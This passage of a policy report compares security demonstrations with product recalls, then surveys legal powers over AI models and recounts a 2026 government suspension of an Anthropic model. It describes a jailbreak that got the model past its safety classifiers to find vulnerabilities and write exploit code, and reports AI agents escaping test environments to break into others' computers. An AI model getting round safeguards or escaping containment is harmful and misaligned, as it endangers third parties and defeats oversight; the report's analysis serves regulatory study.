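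It is hard to tell how much of the record is due to the deadline, because there is no comparison group of similar flaws without one. Average fix times fell from about 80 days to 52 over the three years to 2021, and the team also observed one vendor responding 40 percent faster to flaws in the same product over seven years. Schoen warned that the team's reports may be outliers, because vendors know the team will publish and trust it to be right. His warning supports the idea that the threat of publication works.

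A fix that a vendor has released may not be on anyone's device yet. By Schoen's figures, WebKit, Apple's browser engine, received public patches in 12 days on average, and Apple took another 61 days to ship them to users. The team's newer tables list the first user device known to have received each fix, and most entries in that column read "Unknown". Recall reports give the number of cars repaired, which is a much harder test than the number of patches released.

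Publication also carries a risk that a recall order does not. Project Zero argues that releasing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because each is usually one link in a longer attack that takes skill to complete. Other flaws are easier to exploit. After the method for attacking the DNS flaw leaked, strangers had working code within two days, while many servers were still exposed.

### What else put pressure on makers

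Large customers can do some of a regulator's work, as the hotel chains did when they got Onity to pay for new circuit boards. Pressure from reputation is more diffuse and harder to measure, although Schneier's complaint about Google makes sense only if published flaws reduce a company's sales. This pressure works best when buyers can see who is at fault and can switch to another supplier. A phone user who worries about SS7 gains little by changing carriers, because the competitor uses SS7 too.

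In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against makers of consumer products for unfair or deceptive business practices. It has no general power to order the recall of an insecure product. It investigates the company's conduct, such as a false promise of security, and usually obtains a settlement. In most cases it cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can fine one that later breaks the settlement.

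ASUS advertised its routers as protecting home networks from intruders. In February 2014, intruders used known flaws to reach more than 12,900 storage devices that customers had connected to their routers. According to the FTC, the company was slow to fix the flaws, did not warn customers, and provided an update tool that often showed their software as current when it was not. In a 2016 settlement, ASUS agreed to notify customers about security updates and to submit to independent audits for 20 years. The settlement did more for future customers than for those whose files had already been exposed.

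The FTC came closer to a recall once, in 2013, when the phone maker HTC agreed to develop and release patches for flaws in millions of its devices. The agreement legally bound HTC to repair products already sold, even though the FTC had no formal recall authority over them. But the FTC first had to build a case about the company's conduct, and a company can contest such a case in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because its requirement for a "reasonable" security programme was too vague to enforce. An order to fix a specific flaw would be easier to defend.

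### Coding thirteen cases

The table below sets three yes-or-no questions against thirteen demonstrations.

- **Power:** did a public body have the power to order a remedy for this kind of product? The FTC does not count, since it must first prove misconduct by the company, but an agency that declined to use its power does.
- **Fix:** could someone have delivered a tolerable remedy, or a mitigation strong enough to stop the demonstrated attack in practice, with methods already known at the time?
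- **Repair:** did most exposed units get repaired or withdrawn within a year of someone first showing the attack to the maker, an authority or the public?

The coding of the cases is original to this report. The cases are well-documented ones rather than a random sample, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how often demonstrations succeed in general.

| Case | Power | Fix | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
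| Aurora, 2007 | No | Yes | No |
| DNS, 2008 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OnStar, 2010 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Firesheep, 2010 | No | Yes | No |
| Onity locks, 2012 | No | Yes | Unclear |
| SS7, 2014 | No | No | No |
| Jeep, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abbott pacemakers, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tesla, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia voting machines, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medtronic pumps, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
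| Hyundai and Kia, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saflok locks, 2022 | No | Yes | No |

DNS is the only clear exception to the claim that the conditions are necessary, but one exception is enough to refute it. OnStar, the Abbott pacemakers, and the Hyundai and Kia cars are the three clear exceptions to the claim that they are sufficient. The Medtronic pumps may be a fourth, but no public count shows how many patients had exchanged theirs a year after the Black Hat talk.

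That leaves the weaker reading, that authority and a fix each make repair more likely. Of the six cases with both and a known outcome, three ended in repair, compared with one of the four that had a fix but no authority. The difference is in the direction the claim predicts, but it could easily be due to chance. Assigning the four repairs at random among these ten cases would give at least three of them to the six with an authority about 45 percent of the time.

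Several entries could reasonably be classified differently. If NHTSA's refusal means that it had no power over car theft, Hyundai and Kia move to the other group and the comparison becomes three of five against one of five. The FCC may have had power over SS7, although that changes neither count of exceptions. Tesla is counted as a repair on the company's word that it had updated its cars. If the limit were five years instead of one, OnStar and Firesheep would both count as repairs.

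The table tests the second condition, an available fix, less well than the first. Twelve of the thirteen cases are marked yes for a fix, partly because a later repair proves that one was feasible, as with Abbott's firmware. SS7, the only case without a fix, fits the claim, but a single case is weak evidence. The radio link on freight trains would be a second such case, but nobody staged an attack on a train.

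### Other explanations for the same pattern

Visible danger to life could also explain why some flaws are repaired quickly, and it is hard to separate from legal authority because legislatures give recall powers to agencies that oversee dangerous products. But danger alone does not predict the speed of repairs well. The OnStar attack could disable a car's brakes just as the Jeep attack could, and the thefts of Hyundais and Kias were linked to deaths, yet both repairs were slow. The DNS flaw was repaired even though a poisoned DNS server rarely threatens anyone's life. Danger may matter more when a journalist is driving, which would partly explain why the Jeep was repaired faster than OnStar, but so would the decision to name the manufacturer.

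A single responsible maker seems to help. Fiat Chrysler and Tesla could each act alone, whereas no carrier can repair SS7 for the others. But General Motors was also a single maker, and about 150 vendors took part in the DNS repair. The DNS vendors did not have to agree on a new standard, because a server using random ports still worked with every other server. The number of companies may therefore matter less than whether one of them can make the repair first without losing compatibility.

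Ease of installation is a better predictor of repair. In four of the ten cases with a fix and a known outcome, the owner or operator could install the fix without a technician's visit, a dealer, a clinic or new equipment: the Jeep, Tesla, DNS and Firesheep. Three of those four led to repair within a year, compared with one of the other six, the Virginia voting machines. A split at least this favourable would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The comparison deserves some suspicion, because the criterion was chosen after the outcomes were known and could arguably include the Hyundai software update. But ease of installation also explains why the same OnStar flaw went unrepaired for years and then was fixed within months once General Motors could update the cars over the cellular network.

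The table is skewed toward famous demonstrations. People remember the Jeep demonstration because it led to a recall and Aurora because, surprisingly, it did not, but they forget demonstrations with dull outcomes. For ordinary software flaws, the dull outcome is a patch. Project Zero usually sends vendors a detailed description of a flaw and often code that triggers it, which is close to a security demonstration. Vendors fixed the flaws in more than 95 percent of its counted reports by the deadline, though no one had recall authority over them. If the table included a few dozen of these reports, DNS would not look like an exception. The original claim is plausible for cars, medical devices and infrastructure, but wrong for software in general.

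### The version that survives

A simple inequality captures most of this. Let n be the number of exposed units and c the cost of repairing each one. Let S be what inaction would cost the maker through publicity, lost customers and lawsuits, and Q the further cost it expects from a regulator. A maker that is thinking only of money repairs the product when

n × c < S + Q.

If the repair costs less than S, the maker will act without a regulator, as Tesla might have. If it costs more than S and Q together, the maker won't act even with one. Recall authority changes the outcome only when the cost is between those two amounts, where publicity alone won't make the maker pay but the added threat of an order will. Where the cost is spread over many separate owners, as with Aurora, each owner makes this comparison for its own share, and S is small because the public seldom knows which utility did nothing.

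The inequality also explains the failures of regulated industries. A regulator that keeps a flaw quiet, or decides it is not a defect, brings Q close to zero even though its legal powers have not changed. General Motors before 2014 and Hyundai in 2023 were both in roughly that position regarding a federal recall.

The claim needs rewording. A security demonstration tends to lead to repair when a tolerable remedy exists and whoever must pay for it would lose more by ignoring the problem than by delivering the remedy. Publicity and deadlines are often enough when the remedy is software that is cheap to deliver. Recall authority matters most when each unit is expensive to repair, but only if the regulator is willing to use it.

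The evidence for the part about cheap software fixes is fairly good, since thousands of flaws have been patched. There is much less evidence for the part about recall authority: the extra million vehicles in the Jeep recall, the gap between mandatory and voluntary measures in the utility survey, and a handful of cases that also differed in several other ways.

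## Which legal powers over AI resemble a recall

American regulators can recall the AI software that drives cars because the law treats it as part of the vehicle. No American agency has an equivalent power over a chatbot or the model behind it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission request the recall of a model. The Commission has been able to use that power since 2 August 2026, but by early December it had only asked companies for information.

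### Recalls of driving software

In September 2021 Tesla sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, recognise the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. NHTSA had just begun investigating Teslas that had hit parked fire engines and police cars, and it wrote to ask why the company had not filed a recall. In the agency's view, a manufacturer has to file a recall even if it repairs the safety defect with a remote software update.

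In January 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla to recall Full Self-Driving Beta, an optional system that steered, turned and stopped on city streets while the driver supervised. The software could go straight from a turn-only lane or enter a junction without stopping fully at the stop sign. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled 362,758 cars in February, much as Fiat Chrysler had recalled its Jeeps while denying any defect. In December Tesla recalled about two million more over Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, though it again disagreed with the agency. NHTSA thought the system did too little to stop drivers from misusing it.

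The December remedy may not have worked. When NHTSA closed its crash investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. It then opened an inquiry into the recall, citing crashes of cars that already had the update, and soon counted 20 of them. Part of the update required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Courts had held in the 1970s that a manufacturer is responsible for abuse it could foresee, and NHTSA was applying the same idea to software. But the agency could not check this remedy by inspection, as an engineer can with a new wheel, and had to judge it by how people drove afterwards.

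The most prominent security-style demonstrations against Tesla came from the Dawn Project, a campaign group founded by Dan O'Dowd, whose company sells software to carmakers. In August 2022 the group released footage of a Tesla running over child-sized mannequins on a test track. In response, Tesla sent a legal threat and critics questioned how the group had run the test. The group showed similar scenes in a Super Bowl advertisement on 12 February 2023, four days before news of the first recall.

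The advertisement can't have prompted that recall, because NHTSA had asked for it on 25 January. The 2022 footage came early enough to have prompted it, but the recall concerned junctions and speed limits and did not mention children in the road. The investigation behind the December recall began a year before the footage and relied on real crashes. The Dawn Project may have added to the pressure on the agency, but the record contains little evidence that it prompted either recall.

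California acted faster than NHTSA against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to run cars without drivers, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct how their software responds after a collision. By then the cars were already off the road, so suspending the permits had done more to protect the public than recall law had.

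Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, filed at least four recalls between February 2024 and December 2025. The first covered 444 cars, after two of them hit the same badly towed pickup truck. Waymo operates the whole fleet, so it doesn't have to persuade owners to get their cars fixed, and it has sometimes filed a recall months after finishing the update. A recall of software like this therefore contributes more to the public record than to repairs.

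The December 2025 recall of about 3,000 Waymo cars addressed their driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a news report showed a Waymo doing this in Georgia. The school district in Austin, Texas, then counted at least 19 violations using cameras on its buses, and it recorded more after Waymo said it had updated the software. Nobody staged these violations, but like the academics who tested the OnStar car, the district kept checking after the company announced a fix.

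### What the AI Act means by a recall

The AI Act applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, and separately to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. It defines recall and withdrawal only for systems. To recall a system is to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it for those who already have it. To withdraw a system is to keep it from reaching the market while it is still in the supply chain. By analogy, a company would withdraw a model by refusing new customers and recall it by also cutting off existing ones.

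Both terms are narrower than an American vehicle recall, because the provision on recalling models does not entitle customers to anything in return for the model they lose.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities police most AI systems but not models. The process leading to a recall has four stages.

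1. A scientific panel may alert the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated class, models with "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* adds that a majority of the members must agree.
2. The Commission may request documents and other information from the provider, which "shall supply" them according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.
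3. The AI Office may evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint outside experts and to request access to the model, including its source code.
4. The Commission may request measures. The options in the European Commission's *Article 93* are to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

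The panel's alert is optional, and the Commission can begin by asking for information. At the last stage, the Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. A recall is harsher, yet the text requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". A company would surely argue in court that the Commission had to try mitigation first, since EU law generally requires proportionate measures.

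The provider may also offer commitments before the Commission takes any measure, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle without a finding that they broke the rules. If the American experience is a guide, most recalls of models would happen through such commitments. They would be enforceable, unlike the letters that General Motors sent to truck owners in 1969.

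### What "request" means

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

Commentators disagree about the penalty for withholding information. Christoph puts it at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, while a law firm's article on the legal news site Mondaq puts it at 3 percent. The 3 percent figure appears to be right, because Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaking the rules on models, ignoring a request for information, refusing access and ignoring a requested measure. The lower figure is Article 99's penalty for giving false information to national authorities and the bodies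 that certify AI systems.

A fine still differs from an order that a court can enforce directly, as it can with a vehicle recall. Article 101 makes refusal expensive, but a provider could in principle pay the fine and keep selling. Suppose a model's European customers bring in 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. If the company withdrew the model from Europe, the lost revenue would exceed the largest possible fine after about three and a half months. A company that expected a longer withdrawal, and considered only one fine, might prefer to refuse.

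A company that refused would probably face other consequences too. The Commission could open a new case, business customers might be reluctant to build on a model the regulator wanted withdrawn, and the company would have to defend its refusal in public. Still, the AI Act gives the regulator less leverage the larger the withdrawal, and least when the product is the company's main one.

### Older models and models not yet on the market

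Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Models released since 2 August 2025, including the most capable models of 2026, are already subject to enforcement. The delay matters more for older models that people still use.

It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model that is still in training or that only the company's own staff use. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes a passage of the preamble stating that the definition of a general-purpose model "should not cover" models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. The preamble also exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model if that use is not essential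 to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights in the EU.

The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers thought the exemption put testing beyond the Act. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* printed a statement in Italian from a Commission official, who agreed that the rules do not apply during testing but said they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

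The official's reading makes sense as policy, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the attacking model is for sale. It fits the text less well, since an escaped model has not obviously been "placed on the market". The Commission has two better arguments. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes, and a test that reaches a third party's servers may count as such a test. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so a company that later releases the model may have to show that it managed the risks from that point on.

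Even if the Commission wins that argument, a recall would be the wrong remedy, because it takes a model away from customers and a model in training has none. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run or deleting a model. The Commission could perhaps demand better containment as a mitigation measure, but only after an evaluation.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he is more likely to have seen the letters. According to Mondaq, some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went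 to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

Accounts differ on whether companies had to answer the requests. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In other areas of EU law, a company may decline a simple request but must answer a formal decision, and Mondaq describes the same distinction for certain AI systems. For models, however, Article 91 requires the provider to supply what the Commission requests. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said beforehand that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August. Companies therefore seem to have a duty to answer, but none has tested it by refusing.

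OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, reported in October that the office had found the documents insufficient and had sent formal requests. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records the meeting but doesn't mention an alert.

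The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

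By early December the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, requests for measures or fines under these powers. After only four months, this is weak evidence that it is reluctant to use them. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing its rules on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. Uuk describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its requests with every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. The letter came from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell.

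Staffing and politics may slow enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. It also reported that President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the EU announced a fine on Google. Asking an American company to withdraw its leading model would provoke a much larger dispute, and the Commission would have to be confident of its evidence.

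### How an outsider could start a case in Europe

In the United States, any interested person can petition NHTSA to open a defect case. The EU's AI Office has no equally direct route for a researcher who has found a dangerous flaw in a model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes three channels. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. The whistleblower channel is open to people with a professional connection to the provider. The third channel is for "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI system on someone else's model. A security firm that sells such a system could use it, but an academic who only tests models probably could not.

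The scientific panel is a more promising route. Its alerts can rely on information that members gathered on their own initiative, presumably including a published attack or a private demonstration. The members include Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who each co-founded an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. But an outsider has no right to demand an alert, and most of the 60 members would rarely have time to examine one researcher's claim in detail.

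Publicity can work without a formal channel, because the AI Office is free to act on a newspaper article. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that a well-reported demonstration would lead it to ask questions.

### Stronger powers over AI systems

EU law is stricter with finished AI systems than with models. If a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product safety, finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority can itself ban or withdraw the system. The AI Office has taken over this supervision for systems built on the same company's model, such as a developer's own chatbot. According to a Council of the EU summary of the proposal for that change, the office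 would have a market surveillance authority's powers without formally being one. So the EU may find it easier to make a company withdraw a chatbot than the underlying model.

Most of the rules these powers would enforce have not yet taken effect. Amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Not all member states were ready either. Marcelin found that only eight of the 27 appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

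A rule in force since 2 December 2026 is unusually well suited to demonstrations. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general-purpose image tool breaks the rule if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without major technical changes and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. A tester who generates a sexual image of a consenting colleague has not proved a violation, because consent makes the image lawful, but showing that the tool never checks for consent would be strong evidence of one. Nobody may lawfully run a comparable test with child sexual abuse material. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, individuals can complain to the authorities or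 go to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

Italy has used an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, much like a recall. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing press reports and tests that showed risks to children. The next month it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, after a software bug had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer notices and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

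The ChatGPT case had most parts of a recall: an order, a product people could no longer use, and changes before its return. But the authority's complaint was about privacy, and the changes barely altered the model itself. Data protection law would be poorly suited to removing a model on the grounds that the model could help someone build a weapon.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes closer to solving the problem that NHTSA faced with the Jeep. It covers software and connected devices, whose makers must handle vulnerabilities and provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases. If a product presents a significant cybersecurity risk, a market surveillance authority can require its maker to correct, withdraw or recall it, and in exceptional cases the Commission can act across the EU. A risk is significant if the product's technical characteristics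 indicate a high likelihood of a serious incident, so authorities don't have to wait for a record of past failures.

The Act also makes it easier for outside researchers to report flaws. Every maker must publish a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and have a policy for handling reports, and anyone may report a flaw to a national incident-response team. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of learning of them. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027, and products sold before then are mostly exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them.

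The Act covers only some AI. It would cover an AI assistant that a company sells as an app or inside a toy, along with the remote computing the product needs to work. It probably does not cover a model that customers reach only through a website, because the Act generally leaves pure online services to other laws. The Act also treats a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker exploits, which is a poor fit for a model that misbehaves by itself.

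### What American law can compel

The FTC has forced companies to destroy AI models. In 2021 Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos, after the agency alleged it had misled them. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition to watch shoppers, after the FTC alleged the system had led staff to accuse innocent customers of theft. Deleting a model is more drastic than recalling it. But as with ASUS and HTC, the agency has to build a case about the company's conduct, so it might not be able to act against a dangerous ability in a model that the company described honestly.

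The FTC can also reverse its own orders. In 2024 it stopped the company Rytr from selling an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled that order because it concluded that the tool's potential for misuse was not enough to show that the company had broken the law. If the FTC keeps to that view, a demonstration that someone could misuse a model will rarely be enough for the agency to act.

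California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the law's definition of an incident mostly requires actual harm or a real loss of control, so a staged attack would seldom count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That wording resembles the test for vehicle defects, but the final law dropped the ban.

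Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI, and the state can fine them up to $10,000 per violation. A company has to stop offering the service, as it would after a recall, but the legislature made the decision in advance, and the law gives no agency a general power to judge new dangers.

In September 2026 six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors in an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord was a form of self-policing, and nobody can order a recall under it. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face an FTC case for deception.

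Several bills would have gone further. California's legislature passed one in 2024 that required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that released an advanced system without taking part. Soares reported that after the incidents of July 2026, American lawmakers proposed a "kill switch" that would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models when severe risks arose.

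A requirement to build a shutdown mechanism makes a remedy available, much as the law on medical devices requires makers to plan for patches, but it does not settle who can order its use. A recall power has to settle that and set a standard for deciding when a model is dangerous enough. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That may improve the chances of a federal law, although a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

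The federal government made Anthropic suspend a model in June 2026, but it used export-control law, which exists to keep technology from foreign rivals.

### China's power to suspend a service

China has had an explicit power to suspend AI services since August 2023, when its interim rules on generative AI took effect. A provider that discovers its service has produced illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as training the model further, and report to the authorities. Where no other law sets the penalty, regulators can order a correction and, if the company refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. Users may complain to the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so they leave much the same gap for internal models as the European law.

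The April 2023 draft of China's rules gave providers three months to retrain a model to stop it producing the offending content again. The final rules kept retraining as a remedy but dropped the deadline, perhaps because officials accepted that companies could not guarantee the result. As written, the Chinese power is stronger than the European one because a regulator can suspend the service directly. But "illegal content" includes political speech that the government wants to suppress, so the power serves censorship as well as safety.

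The table compares the main instruments as of early December 2026. In the last column, "yes" means an outsider has a formal route to the body that decides, and "indirectly" means the body may act on a demonstration but has no duty to consider it.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | What can be ordered | Can an outside demonstration start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | Defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk | NHTSA, with court review | Notice and free repair, replacement or refund | Yes, by petition |
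| California robotaxi permits | Unsafe operation or misleading the state | Department of Motor Vehicles | Immediate suspension | Indirectly |
| AI Act, models | Measure "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall by request, backed by fines | Indirectly, through the panel or the press; yes for downstream providers |
| AI Act, systems | Risk together with a breach, or a banned practice | National authorities or AI Office | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, by complaint |
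| EU data protection law | Unlawful use of personal data | National data protection authorities | Ban on processing the data | Yes, if the complainant's own data are involved; otherwise indirectly |
| Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | Significant cybersecurity risk | National authorities; Commission in exceptional cases | Correction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, by reporting the vulnerability |
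| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive conduct | FTC, with court review | Changes in conduct, sometimes deletion of a model | Indirectly |
| California law on advanced models | Breach of transparency or reporting duties | Attorney general and courts | Civil penalties; no recall | Only if it shows a reportable incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Breach of transparency or reporting duties | Attorney general and courts | Civil penalties; no recall | Indirectly |
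| White House accord | None in law | The companies | Nothing | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Illegal content or another breach | Chinese regulators | Correction or suspension of the service | Yes, by complaint |

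## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to require a licence before any foreign national could use it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safeguard. The suspension is the closest AI parallel to the Jeep recall. In both cases, researchers showed how to misuse a product already on sale, a public authority intervened, and the maker changed the product.

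### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that in April Anthropic gave a Mythos model only to a limited group of companies and institutions because it considered wider distribution too risky. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work. Fable 5's safeguards include safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

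Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way to prompt the model into producing what its safeguards should block. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Only press reports describe how the finding reached the government, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) collects several of them. According to these reports, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted officials, who then told Anthropic that the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. One outlet's anonymous source said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Anthropic's public statement did not mention such a group, though officials would presumably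 have told the company about one.

The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, a person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, "until further notice" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models worldwide within hours.

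Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he kept the remaining restrictions and reserved the right to adjust them. On 30 June he announced the end of the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

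### Two accounts of the danger

The administration presented the letter as a last resort against a company that would not cooperate. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, and that the company had refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official claimed to have spent hours "begging" the company to work with the government, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

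In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding minor. It said the demonstration had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It did not think the finding justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

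To support this, Anthropic later published a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, a foreign spy could have obtained anything the reported jailbreak provided from a Chinese model instead.

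The comparison is good evidence of what the Amazon researchers showed, but weaker evidence of what someone else could have done with their method. An attacker with more time might have obtained something that only a Mythos-class model can produce. The administration has published nothing showing that this was possible, and Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability. Anthropic's first statement was incomplete, since it mentioned the discovery of vulnerabilities but not the exploit code.

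Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, but very few of them can have seen the evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, wrote in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper. She called the order misguided. Her view deserves weight, though Anthropic had shared the paper with her and asked for her opinion.

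Anthropic's own account is compatible with the accusation that it refused to act. On 12 June it had received only verbal evidence and had to work out which report the government probably meant. A company in that position, convinced that the finding was trivial, could well have declined to withdraw its main new product within a few hours. Reuters' source also said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, which would have made a sudden request to withdraw it harder to accept. No official has publicly confirmed that approval.

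### The new classifier

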